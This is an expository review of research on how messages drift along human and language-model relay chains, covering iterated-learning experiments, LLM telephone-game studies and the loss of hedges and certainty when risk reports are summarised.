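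Each person in this model acts reasonably. When a message is noisy, leaning towards a sensible prior makes a person's estimate more accurate on average. The bias can still grow along the chain because each person applies this correction to a message that already includes the corrections of everyone before them.

### The fish experiments

Xu and Griffiths tested the equation with pictures of fish that differed only in width. Students first learned to tell fish-farm fish from ocean fish, which gave them a prior for the width of a fish-farm fish. The training fish averaged 3.66 cm wide in one group and 4.72 cm in the other. Each student then saw a fish on a screen for half a second and adjusted a second fish to match it from memory. The first person in each group saw 120 widths spread evenly between 2.63 and 5.75 cm. Each later person saw the previous person's 120 answers, and each group had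 eighteen people.

The first person's answers averaged 4.2 cm in both groups. The eighteenth person's averaged 3.20 cm in the group that had trained on narrower fish and 3.68 cm in the other, so the groups separated in the direction the model predicts. The size of the errors implies a λ of about 0.66, which means each person's answers moved roughly a third of the way from the previous person's answers to the value their group was approaching.

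The difference between the groups was highly significant, but the test treats the 120 sequences as independent even though the same eighteen people handled all of them, so one unusual person could have shifted every sequence. A second experiment avoids this problem because each of its 40 students formed a separate chain, reproducing their own earlier answers without realising it. The group averages settled at 3.32 and 4.01 cm (p = 0.021). But this experiment is poor evidence that chains from different starting points meet, because the researchers excluded anyone whose chains did not.

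In both experiments, the groups ended below the averages they had trained on. To find out why, Xu and Griffiths ran the task with no training, and the chains settled at an average of 3.54 cm. They conclude that people arrive expecting fairly narrow fish and blend this expectation with their training. That could explain the result for the group trained on 4.72 cm, but the groups trained on 3.66 cm ended at 3.20 and 3.32 cm, which are below both 3.54 and 3.66. The 3.54 cm average has a standard error of about 0.15 cm, which may be enough to account for the discrepancy. People may also have tended to make each fish slightly too narrow.

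Such a habit would shift the final result by more than any one person adds. If each person adds a fixed amount *b*, on top of the pull towards the prior, the chain settles at the prior mean plus *b* / (1 − λ). With λ at 0.66, making every fish 0.1 cm too narrow lowers the final average by 0.3 cm. In the risk example, if each writer adds 2 points of alarm, a long chain settles at 40 instead of 30 when λ is 0.8, and at 70 when λ is 0.95. The shift grows with λ because people who copy more faithfully also copy more of the slant that earlier writers added.

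A final experiment gave students a prior with two peaks by training them on two species of fish, one narrower than the other. When colour showed which species a fish belonged to, the chains of 34 out of 35 people ended in two separate clusters. When the fish were grey, this happened for 18 out of 34 people. A chain that returns to its prior can therefore end near either peak rather than in the middle. If officials expect any strange result to be either a harmless glitch or deliberate deception, ambiguous findings may end up being reported as one or the other.

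### When people report only their best guess

In most summaries, the writer states what they think is most likely, so sampling may be the wrong assumption. Griffiths and Kalish also analysed the case where people always adopt the most probable conclusion, in which the outcome depends on how informative the messages are.

In the earlier example, the group had a 70% prior that a system is safe. Suppose that half of the messages are now too vague to favour either conclusion. A chain of samplers still ends with 70% of people concluding "safe". If people instead pick the most probable conclusion, Griffiths and Kalish's formula gives 92%. It would also give 92% if the prior were only 51%, because people who favour "safe" even slightly would choose it every time a message is vague.

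If no message were vague, the same people would end at 50%, since each clear message would outweigh their prior. But if they began more than 90% sure that the system was safe, even a clear warning that they considered 90% reliable would not change their minds, so the first reader would not pass it on.

A chain of learners can turn a slight bias into a strong one. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths modelled learners with a slight preference for regular languages. Before the learners saw any examples, each fully regular language was about 1.7 times as probable as each fully irregular one. When every learner saw ten examples and picked the most probable language, that ratio grew to more than 4,000 to 1. The fully regular languages together had 2% of the prior probability, but they made up 58% of the outcome with ten examples per learner and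 84% with three. The prior matters more when each message contains less, which is a reason to worry about passing reports along as summaries.

People show a similar pattern. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reviews two experiments in which adults learned a miniature language from the previous person in a chain. The first learner's language varied unpredictably, and the variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

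### When the group disagrees

A real chain might include an engineer, a lawyer and a press officer with quite different priors. *When extremists win*, by Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, shows that such a chain generally doesn't end near the average of its members' views.

In one simulation, each learner saw ten sentences from an artificial language and wrote ten for the next learner. Half the learners had a weak expectation that 67% of sentences would follow a certain grammatical rule. The other half had a strong expectation that only 9% would. The average expectation was 38%, but the chains settled at 27%. Learners with the weak expectation ended up following the rule 36% of the time instead of 67%, while those with the strong expectation moved only from 9% to 17.5%.

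The equation for ratings shows why. Each person pulls the message towards their prior with a strength of 1 − λ, so the chain settles at an average of the priors weighted by that strength. In this simulation, this strength was 0.23 for the weakly biased learners and 0.52 for the strongly biased ones, and the weighted average is indeed 27%.

In an organisation, four people in five might have a prior mean of 30 and a λ of 0.8, while the fifth has a prior mean of 90 and a λ of 0.2. If they handle messages in random order, a long chain settles at an average of 60, compared with 42 for the simple average of their prior means. The chain settles higher because the fifth person gives more weight to their own prior, and so has as much influence as the other four combined.

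Navarro and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which 5% of learners strongly expected the rule, the other 95% had no bias either way, and almost 80% of sentences ended up following the rule. They seem to have assumed fairly long messages, because the same weighted average gives 61% for messages of ten sentences and 78% for messages of a hundred. Unbiased learners copy long messages more closely, so they preserve more of what the strongly biased learners wrote.

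In these simulations, people with different priors appear at random. In an official chain, the order is usually fixed, and it affects the final version. The weight of the original report in that version is the product of everyone's λ. After four people with a λ of 0.8, the weight is 0.41. If a fifth person with a λ of 0.2 then approves the text, it falls to 0.08. A stubborn person near the end of a short chain can therefore determine most of the final version.

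### Fresh evidence and fuller messages

In the chains described so far, each person learns only from the person before. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, drop this restriction and conclude that what people end up learning then depends on the world as well as on their priors.

Suppose the true rating is 60 and each person also sees some evidence of their own, which on average points to 60. Each person gives a weight of 0.2 to their prior mean of 30, 0.6 to the message and 0.2 to the new evidence. The chain now settles at 45 instead of 30. The new evidence stops the drift partway, and the more weight people give it relative to the prior, the closer the chain stays to the truth.

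But each person would also have concluded 45 without any message, by giving their prior and their own evidence equal weight, so the earlier people's work has added nothing. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2009 study in which Beppu and Griffiths found the same. When people passed on examples, which the next person could not tell apart from data about the world, those at the end of the chain did no better than somebody who had seen only the data. When people instead passed on the probability they gave to each possible theory, later people found the right answer however little new data each of them saw.

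For a rating, passing on everything means stating how much evidence is behind it. The next person can then add their own evidence to the total and count the shared prior only once. If the prior of 30 and each person's evidence of 60 carry equal weight, the average after *n* people is (30 + 60*n*) / (*n* + 1), which is 45 after one person, 54 after four and 57.3 after ten. The same ten people do much better with the same evidence because they know how much of it is behind the previous message. Caveats about the number of test runs or the version of the model also help readers judge how much weight to give a rating. Without them, a reader has to guess how far to trust the number and falls back on their prior.

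Most summaries fall somewhere between an example and a complete set of beliefs. Whalen and colleagues tested one such case with 927 people recruited online. Each participant had to work out which of eight blocks were "blickets". They saw the previous person's full list of answers, with no indication of how sure that person was, and watched a machine test two, four or six of the blocks. The machine lit up for 90% of tests on blickets and 10% of tests on other blocks. Passing on the lists generally improved accuracy over the first few people, but accuracy then levelled off, often short of the right answer when the rule was hard or people had seen few tests.

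Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, objects that knowledge must be able to build up without people communicating whole beliefs, because otherwise they could never have acquired the ability to communicate them. In her view, communicating beliefs only speeds up the process.

Rereading the evaluator's report gives an official no new evidence, but in the equation it has the same effect as new evidence, because it pulls the rating back towards 60 at every link. But people in a chain can also count the same evidence twice. Navarro and colleagues simulate twelve jurors who have all seen the same trial. Each juror thinks there is a 60% chance that the plaintiff is in the right, then glimpses the previous juror's vote and treats it as independent information that is 90% reliable. By the twelfth juror, the chance of a vote for the plaintiff has risen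 to 67%, although nobody has learned anything new, and the jurors usually end up voting as a block. Officials who have all read the same news stories about an AI system could make the same mistake with each other's summaries.

### Does the drift stop?

A chain of people who all sample from the same prior cannot, on average, end past that prior, but the chains in the triclosan simulation can. In Xu and Griffiths's equation, people tone down a message more extreme than their own view, whereas worried speakers in the simulation make it even more extreme.

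With λ at 0.8, each link multiplies the message's distance from the prior by 0.8. The simulated group with a prior concern of 0.65 has a balance point at a signal of 0.35. For a message of twenty statements, each link multiplies the distance from that point by 1.05 on average, until the message is entirely one-sided.

A chain that ends past its prior is not enough to show runaway amplification. The jurors' chain passes its prior and stops, and so does one whose members report only their best guess or add a constant slant. Other observations separate the models better:

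| Observation | Drift that stops | Runaway amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Average change at successive links | Gets smaller | Gets larger until the message is one-sided |
| Two different messages sent through similar groups | End up closer together | Move further apart |
| A very alarming message sent through a mildly worried group | Becomes less alarming | Becomes more alarming |

The third test requires measuring the group's prior on the same scale as the messages. Asking people how worried they are may not work, since a mildly worried person might still think that most of the facts worth repeating are negative. It would be better to ask some of them to write a message about the subject before they have read any, and calculate each message's signal.

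Taken together, the experiments fit best with drift that stops, but at a point more alarming than people's stated opinions. This conclusion is tentative, because no one has run the three tests in the table on messages about risk. The equation that Jagiello and Hills fitted to their written chains levels off before the extreme. It has the same form as Xu and Griffiths's, with a λ of about 0.57. Comparing the messages with the participants' average concern is less informative, because it treats concern and signal as the same scale. On that comparison, the real triclosan chains seem to favour the runaway model, since the articles were already more alarming than the average concern and the messages became more negative still.

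Runaway amplification starts slowly, although it sounds like the greater danger. After four links, the simulated chain has moved a neutral message's signal only from 0.50 to 0.53. Over the same four links, a chain that drifts towards its prior with a λ of 0.8 loses 59% of the difference between what the evaluator reported and what everyone already believed.

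## Language models relaying text to one another

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be any link in a relay chain. An executive's staff may use one to shorten a report, and some AI systems consist of several models that write to each other with nobody reading the messages in between. Models are also easier to experiment on than people. Only ten of the triclosan chains had a tenth person, but a researcher can send one text through a model thousands of times.

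Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, did this with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, a copy of the model with no memory of earlier steps received the previous message and an instruction to "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". Each chain had 100 steps, and most experiments used 100 chains for each starting text. At the end of each chain, the model rewrote the last message for a human reader. A model that follows this instruction to share the important parts has to leave something out at every step, so these chains are a harsher test than relays in which the model is told to preserve everything.

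### Which facts survive

To follow the loss of facts, Ghafouri and Ferrara invented a 195-word news article about a city, Riverside, that plans to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. They tracked 26 pieces of information in it. On average, 8.8 of these (34%) reached step 100, in a message of about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off at around nine. Some kinds of information disappeared much faster than others:

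| Kind of information | Steps until half had gone | Left at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | More than 100 | 100% |
| Organisation, sum of money, quantities | More than 100 | 50% or more |
| Dates, vote count, people's names | 7 to 57 | 25% to 50% |
| Percentages, quotations, duration | 1 to 3 | Less than 25% |
| Hedges, and opinions held by people in the article | 1 | Less than 25% |

A chain of four or five links would therefore keep most of the names and dates but lose at least half of the hedges at the first link.

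However, this ranking comes from a single article with only two hedges. One came from a councilman who opposed the plan and the other was in an aside about the mayor, whereas the whole article was about Riverside. The ranking may partly reflect how central each detail was to the story, in which case a hedge attached to a report's main finding might last longer.

A count of surviving pieces also misses distortion. In the original article, the councilman argued that the timeline was unrealistic and the budget likely to increase, and mentioned a parks project that had gone 40% over budget. In the final message that Ghafouri and Ferrara print, the libraries face "a high probability of schedule delays" and possible overruns "of up to 40%". The message no longer mentions the councilman, so one opponent's opinion reads as an unattributed assessment of risk. The 40% would still count as a surviving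 piece, although it is now a forecast for the libraries instead of the parks project's overrun.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model mainly deletes information and seldom replaces it. That may be true on average, but the model invented a good deal in another of their printed examples. The original was a short post by someone moving to Seattle for a job at a tech company. By the end, this person was looking for housing in three named areas and had to live near the railway, none of which was in the post. The date of their last day at the old job had become the start date of the new one.

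### Expressed certainty meets in the middle

The experiment on certainty used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely tentative to extremely assertive. Their certainty scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (absolute certainty). After 100 steps, the ten average scores were around 4.4 and within 0.6 points of each other. Scores for the four most tentative texts had risen by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and scores for the five most assertive had fallen by 1.3 to 2.6.

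Relaying can make a tentative warning sound more certain and an assertive one less certain, so an evaluator who calls a finding preliminary may sound about as sure as one who calls it conclusive. In one tentative text, any effect on calorie intake was "speculative" and people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". Its relayed version cited "recent research" and stated that people typically make up for the saved calories later in the day. One assertive text called weight loss "certain and beyond question", but its relayed version said only that people use sweeteners to help manage their weight.

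The drop in assertiveness may be less worrying than it looks, because the most assertive texts were close to parody (one called doubt "pure delusion") and a good human editor would have toned them down too. None of the texts included data, so the experiment cannot show whether a strong claim backed by strong evidence would lose as much assertiveness. Chatbot summaries of scientific papers are a better test of that.

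It is also unclear how much of this narrowing would happen in a short chain. If the range of scores had narrowed at a constant rate, each step would have reduced it by about 2%, and four steps by about 8%. The early steps probably narrowed it more, because most changes in these experiments were fastest at the start.

Researchers call a state towards which texts move, whatever their starting point, an *attractor*. It plays the same role here as the shared prior in the mathematical chains. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, devised a way to measure attractors. They scored each text before and after 50 steps and fitted a straight line:

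final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

The attractor's position is the score that the line leaves unchanged, which is *I* / (1 − *s*), and its strength is 1 − *s*. Suppose that *I* is 3 and *s* is 0.25. The position is then 3 / 0.75 = 4 and the strength is 0.75, so a text that starts at 0 ends at 3, and one that starts at 8 ends at 5. With a strength of 1, the final score would not depend on the starting text. In the certainty experiment, the gap between the more cautious half of the texts and the more assertive half shrank from 3.06 to 0.25, which implies a strength of about 0.92.

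### How the instruction changes the drift

Perez and colleagues used six older models, the newest of which was GPT-4o-mini, and 20 texts by human writers. They gave the models one of three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Looser tasks produced stronger attractors, with strength about 0.3 higher for continuing than for rephrasing. In a further experiment with one model, they varied only how much they asked it to change the text, from "very minor" to "radical", and found the same pattern for everything they measured except length.

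One starting text was an angry message to a former friend, whom the writer called an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the writer was still ending the friendship over a false accusation, but in the tone of a formal letter. After 50 rounds in which the model continued the text instead of rephrasing it, the message had become a tribute to a friend who had died.

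Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, had a stronger attractor than positivity, reading difficulty or length, and fell to almost zero within a few steps. This is expected because companies train their models to avoid such language, and it shows that a habit from training can act like a prior.

Testing a model on a single summary can be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B started out less toxic than Llama 3 8B, but after nine steps Llama was much less toxic than Mistral. But Perez and colleagues found that they could predict fairly well from the first ten steps where a chain would be at step 50. A company could therefore learn a lot about its own chain of models from a short trial.

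A straight line can only have one attractor, so it can't describe some of their results. With the two Llama models, the positivity scores ended up in two clusters, much as the grey fish did for some of Xu and Griffiths's participants. In such cases, the position of the fitted attractor would poorly predict where any particular text ends up.

Language models can alter facts when relaying a text, even under strict instructions. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) told models, which were small even for the time, to translate English texts into another language and back for 100 rounds while preserving all of the meaning. A stronger model split each new version into separate statements and checked them against the original.

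News stories that went through French, German or Dutch stayed fairly accurate, while those that went through Thai deteriorated quickly. In the hardest tests, several models shared the work and each round passed through two or four foreign languages. After ten rounds, the original supported only 5% to 8% of the statements in the new versions, and after 100 rounds, 4%. Ten of these rounds involved 30 to 50 separate translations, so they are not comparable with ten people passing a report along in an office.

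In one chain through Thai, the original story described a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds the story was nearly intact, but the car was only damaged and was worth "up to" that amount. By the tenth round, a bus was fined $50,000 because a rock fell off it. By the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. As with the 40% in the library article, the number stayed the same while its meaning changed, here from the car's value to a fine and then to compensation.

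Mohamed and colleagues found that text drifted less with a more detailed prompt, which forbade the model to add, omit or modify anything, and with a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. With the temperature close to zero, translations through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran Gemini at its default temperature of 1, so they might have seen less loss at a lower temperature.

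### Disagreement turns into a list

A text that set out three viewpoints on data privacy retained an average of 0.91 of them after 100 steps, with most of the loss in the first 20. The share of messages that acknowledged any trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. The viewpoint count is crude, since a viewpoint counted as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, but the printed example supports it. The original contrasted what different people believe, while the relayed version was a numbered list of trade-offs, such as "Utility vs. Security", that weren't attributed to anyone.

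If evaluators disagreed about whether an AI system was safe to release, a chain like this might turn their dispute into a list of considerations to balance, and an official who read the list would not know that anyone had objected.

Less obvious arguments also lost more of their key terms than obvious ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote four arguments about housing and four about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Half were "strong", meaning that they readily come to mind and seem relevant, and half were "weak", meaning valid but less obvious. When all four arguments on a topic were passed along together, the strong ones kept 25% of their key terms and the weak ones 14%. Whether an argument was for or against the proposal made almost no difference.

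When each argument was passed along on its own, the gap mostly disappeared. The researchers therefore suggest that competition between arguments eliminates the weaker ones. Their direct test of whether competition hurt weak arguments more than strong ones was not significant (p = 0.13), but with only eight arguments it could easily have missed a real effect. The idea is worth testing properly on risk reports, because a caveat about test conditions is often this sort of valid but unexciting point.

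### Threats, emotions and the final rewrite

Human chains tend to favour negative information, and at least one early model did too. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT-3 material from earlier studies of people. Over five experiments, the model retained more negative and threat-related content than alternatives, and also favoured social information and gender stereotypes. Acerbi and Stubbersfield warn that models could magnify people's taste for content that is appealing but not necessarily informative. Derex and colleagues conclude that these preferences probably exist in everyday human culture and not only in the laboratory, since models learn from text that people wrote.

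Favouring threats is sometimes useful. In PsyPost's *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias* (2023), one of the researchers gives the example of a climber, who would want a daily briefing to emphasise a storm. The same tendency would be unwelcome in a news summary.

Ghafouri and Ferrara found something that looks like the opposite. They wrote posts about moving to Seattle for a new job in different emotional tones. In one experiment, the average emotional intensity fell from 4.2 to about 2 on a seven-point scale, mostly within the first ten steps. In another, a second model judged which of five emotions best fitted each message. This is how often it chose the emotion of the original post:

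| Original emotion | Step 10 | Step 100 | Rewritten for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

The second model had to pick one of these five emotions, with no option to answer "none". A flat message about a worrying move would therefore still count as anxious, so the high figures for anxiety and anger do not show that those messages stayed intense. The forced choice may also explain why 61% of the versions of the disgusted post counted as hopeful after 100 steps. That post consisted mostly of insults about the old employer, and without them it is about someone starting a new job.

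The anxious posts changed most at the last step, when the model rewrote them for a human reader. Over half of them then came across as hopeful. This could be serious in an official chain, where the last writer addresses the decision-maker. But making a post about a new job more cheerful is different from playing down a hazard, and the version of the library article that Gemini wrote for human readers still warned of "significant risks".

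Emotion survived much better in an experiment with short stories. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, compared people with ChatGPT-3 over three retellings of 116 stories. Human raters found the stories about as happy or sad after three retellings as in the original versions, whether people or ChatGPT-3 had retold them.

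The two results may be consistent. The story writers had instructions to avoid words such as "happy" and "sad", so the emotion came from the events. Much of the emotion in the Seattle posts came from capital letters, exclamation marks and insults, which a model can easily drop while keeping the facts. If this explanation is right, evaluators who want later readers to understand how serious a finding is should rely on a plain account of what the AI system did, because strong adjectives may be dropped.

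The comparison with Acerbi and Stubbersfield depends partly on what each study measured. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which pieces of the original the model kept, whereas the raters in the story experiment judged each new version as a whole, including anything the reteller had added. A model could keep more of the negative pieces without making the whole text feel more negative. None of these experiments measured signal as the triclosan study did, and none used a report about an AI risk, so they don't show whether a chain of models would strengthen or weaken such a warning.

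### What human readers noticed

Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave the original and relayed texts to human readers, with about 200 people in each experiment. People who read the original library article answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for the relayed version. Readers of the relayed version did worse because it left out the answers to two of the questions, the number of new jobs and the name of the councilman who objected, not because it was harder to remember. They scored 78% and 88% on the other two questions. They also felt less able to form an opinion, which suggests they noticed that something was missing.

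In the experiment on certainty, by contrast, readers preferred the relayed texts. On a seven-point scale, the credibility of a hedged text rose from 3.78 to 4.42 and that of an assertive one from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also thought the relayed versions had a more appropriate level of confidence. The originals were so extreme that almost any normal prose might have been rated higher. Even so, readers found the hedged text more credible after relaying had made it more confident and added a mention of "recent research" without any new evidence.

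Together, these results do not show that people trust a text more as it loses facts, because one group of readers rated credibility and another answered the factual questions, and the two groups read about different subjects. Each comparison also used only one relayed version of each text, which may not be typical of the 100 the chains produced.

Readers did notice when a text became less balanced. Their ratings of how fairly it presented different perspectives fell from 5.90 to 4.85 for data privacy, and from 6.46 to 4.46 for the controversial speaker. A missing viewpoint may be easier to notice than a missing hedge, because a sentence still looks complete without its hedge.

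### Chains of models and chains of people

Models and people both lose content quickly at first and more slowly later, and both tend to drop doubts and sources. They also invent details that others later in the chain accept. One of Allport and Postman's participants added an accident to the subway scene, and something very similar happened in the Seattle housing search.

Models seem to keep more of a message than people do, however. Gemini's messages still had a third of their content after 100 steps, far more than the human chains would keep after ten links at their measured rates of loss. The materials and methods differed too much for a precise comparison.

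Breithaupt and colleagues also found that ChatGPT did nearly all of its shortening in the first retelling and then mostly swapped words for synonyms, whereas 55% to 60% of the concepts in each human retelling were new. One original story was about a lonely man whose neighbours used work as an excuse to avoid discussing politics with him. ChatGPT wrote that they declined "due to work", as though this were the real reason. The human retellers dropped the neighbours and eventually had the man arguing about politics with his wife. ChatGPT's mistake was smaller but would be harder to spot, because it appeared in all three versions.

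ChatGPT also used about half as many negations as people did. This might matter for safety reports, where reassuring results are often stated as negatives. For example, the invented evaluator reported that the model never touched the log when its instructions forbade it. No one has tested whether models drop such statements more readily than other statements.

These experiments mostly used ordinary prose. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) points out that earlier studies of model relays kept the message format fixed, although many working systems have models exchange structured data rather than prose.

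Perhaps the most important difference is that separate chains using the same model tend to lose the same kinds of information and drift towards the same level of confidence. The triclosan chains lost different information, so officials at the ends of them could have recovered a lot by comparing what they had received. Three officials whose staff all used the same model might find that their briefings agreed, and take this as confirmation that the briefings were accurate.

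Using different models for the separate briefings might help, because models have different attractors. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, some models lengthened texts over time and others shortened them. Mixing models within one chain is less promising. When Mohamed and colleagues had Llama and Mistral share the translations through French, the results were less accurate than when either model worked alone.

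## Handing over a report under instructions to preserve it

Ghafouri and Ferrara told Gemini to share the important parts of each message, so their 100-step chains had to lose some information. Someone handing over a job usually wants the next person to have all the information. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Sicheng Zeng tested whether language models can pass a message along intact when instructed to.

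### Copying twelve facts

Zeng used a program to write short work briefs from templates. Each brief contained twelve invented facts about a software migration, a technical incident or a logistics job, such as who owned the task, how many days remained and which change the team must never reverse. A model read the brief and rewrote it in full, a fresh copy of the model did the same with that version, and so on for six links. To measure how many facts survived each link, a strong model answered twelve questions using only the latest message.

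The messages came in five formats. Two were prose, one of them with an added instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly. The other three were a form with six fixed fields; a list that split each fact into subject, relation and object; and a list of labels with their values.

When the relay was a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts reached the end in every format. Ordinary prose lost 0.4 percentage points between the first link and the sixth, and prose with the exact-copy instruction lost nothing. The list of labels and values did worst, but its losses came when the first model converted the brief, and there were no measurable losses after that. When Zeng also asked the models at each link to analyse which part of the brief was most urgent, they wrote 24% to 53% more text but were just as accurate.

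A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. That is an average loss of 3% to 8% per link, compared with about 20% at the later links of the triclosan chains, where people spoke from memory. A search for the exact wording of each fact gave similar totals:

| Format (small model) | Facts left after 1 link | After 6 links |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with exact-copy instruction | 95% | 82% |
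| Form with fixed fields | 84% | 80% |
| Ordinary prose | 87% | 71% |
| Subject, relation and object | 83% | 65% |
| Labels and values | 73% | 59% |

The small model had trouble filling in the form, but once a fact was in its field, it tended to stay there. Prose was easier for the model to write but gradually lost facts as it was passed along. Zeng suggests having a strong model fill in the form before weaker ones pass it on, but did not test this.

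A capable model can therefore avoid drift when it has to copy a list of definite facts. Zeng's briefs had no padding, and all twelve facts counted equally, so no model had to judge what mattered. The facts also had exact answers. An evaluator's report will have some facts like this, such as the number of runs and the model version, and a good relay should be able to keep them.

A relay that preserves all the facts in a report also preserves its mistakes. In some of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced the task owner's name with a wrong one after the third link and let the chain run for three more links. The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of these chains, depending on the format. The right name survived about equally often in matching chains without the change. The error had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts. Nothing else in the brief identified the right owner,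 so even a careful person could not have corrected the name without the original.

Evaluators could make some errors easier to catch by stating a result in two ways. If a report gives both "6 of 200 runs" and "3%", and someone later changes 200 to 20, the two figures no longer match. We don't know whether a model would notice the mismatch, because Zeng planted only errors that a reader could not detect from the rest of the message.

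### When the task is more than copying

Zeng concludes that information collapses along a chain only if the model is weak or has a duty to transform the content. Summarising is such a duty, because the writer has to choose what to leave out and reword the rest. This reading of the evidence is plausible, but Zeng's experiments bear only on the claim about weak models, since none of the chains had to shorten anything. The claim about transforming content relies on comparisons with other researchers' chains, which used different models and texts. Even the evidence on weak models comes from just two models, which differed in maker as well as size.

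One of the collapses that Zeng cites is weak evidence about relaying. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, gave 200 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4.1 mini. It answered 90.7% correctly when it saw the questions directly. A chain of five copies scored 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing. However, the first copy was instructed to analyse the question in two or three paragraphs without answering it. The next copy saw only that analysis, and none of the later ones saw the question, so the chain had to answer from a description of it.

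The results also look unlike drift. Accuracy had already fallen to 41.2% with two copies and was 43.5% with three, so most of the loss happened at the first handoff. In another version, the first copy passed on its probability for each of the four options instead of a written analysis. Chains of three then got 75.2% right, compared with 58.1% for prose on the same 50 questions. Ao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the message's format, but the first copy was also allowed to work out the answer in this version, which it was forbidden to do in the prose version.

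Their mathematical result is more useful here. They prove that a chain whose members add no new evidence cannot, on average, make better decisions than an ideal decision-maker who sees everything the chain started with. Under one standard way of scoring forecasts, the total loss is the sum of the losses at each link, none of which can be negative. So a reviewer who only rereads the summary cannot restore what an earlier writer removed, but one who runs a new test or goes back to the logs might.

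The wording of the instructions should also matter. Wenxuan Wang, Maarten Sap and colleagues tested this in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of experiments that use language models to simulate human groups. They reran a telephone game in which fifteen models had been told to be as accurate as possible when passing a message along. Without that phrase, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster.

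They also ran chains with instructions to be as *inaccurate* as possible, and found no significant difference between these and the chains with no instruction about accuracy (p = 0.079). The estimated difference was four times as large as the one from removing the phrase, but much less precise, so the result does not show that a model given no instruction about accuracy distorts a message as badly as one told to be inaccurate.

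The team regard the accuracy of the original chains as an artefact of the instruction, because they want to know whether models behave like people, who pass on gossip without being told to preserve it. But an organisation that uses models to relay its reports can benefit from this result, because it can write the instruction itself. In Zeng's chains, too, the exact-copy instruction raised the small model's final score for prose from 71% to 82%.

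### Preserving how sure the writer was

Unlike a deadline, a finding can be partly preserved, as when its caveat is dropped. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them small or inexpensive, to paraphrase single sentences: 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of the latter chosen because they contained wording such as "suggests". Another model compared each paraphrase with its original and judged which sounded more certain. People often disagree about such comparisons, but this model's judgements matched the average human view at least as well as a typical person's did.

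Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases, depending on the model, and in 24% to 38% of the medical ones. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. One X-ray report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what the image showed, and the paraphrase named it as the cause. When the models rewrote the scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times*, the share that changed rose to as much as 75%, which supports Zeng's view that transforming a text is riskier than restating it.

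Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The effect accumulates but seems to slow down. If each paraphrase had carried an independent 20% risk, about 67% of the sentences would have changed after five. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came at the first paraphrase.

Better instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. It got worse when the models always chose the most probable word, even though a low temperature had helped preserve facts in Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains. An organisation that adjusts its models for factual accuracy should therefore check separately whether they keep the caveats.

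Some doubt never gets into the message. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when AI systems work together. Suppose a model has to choose one of three search queries. It might give the first a 95% chance of being the best, or it might rate the three at 36%, 34% and 30%. In both cases it sends the first query, and the system that receives it cannot distinguish a confident choice from a near tie. The paper uses the term *confidence laundering* for cases where later systems treat an uncertain decision as reliable because it arrives in a tidy form. An evaluator who writes "passed" for both a comfortable pass and a borderline one creates the same problem.

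They argue mostly from principle, but they also ran a small experiment with a single handoff. A model with 1.5 billion parameters used a web search to answer each question 20 times. If its answers varied a lot, the researchers counted it as uncertain about that question. They measured how well a second program could detect this uncertainty from different kinds of message. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that the program rated a randomly chosen uncertain answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

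| What the model handed over | Ranking score | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.62 | 70% |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.67 | 77% |
| Answer and a description of its doubts | 0.79 | 79% |
| Answer and data from inside the model | 0.87 | 89% |

Shi and colleagues emphasise the last row because they want AI systems to pass their internal data to one another. A human reader could not use that data, so for a written report the interesting comparison is between the two middle rows, where a description in words conveyed more than a number did.

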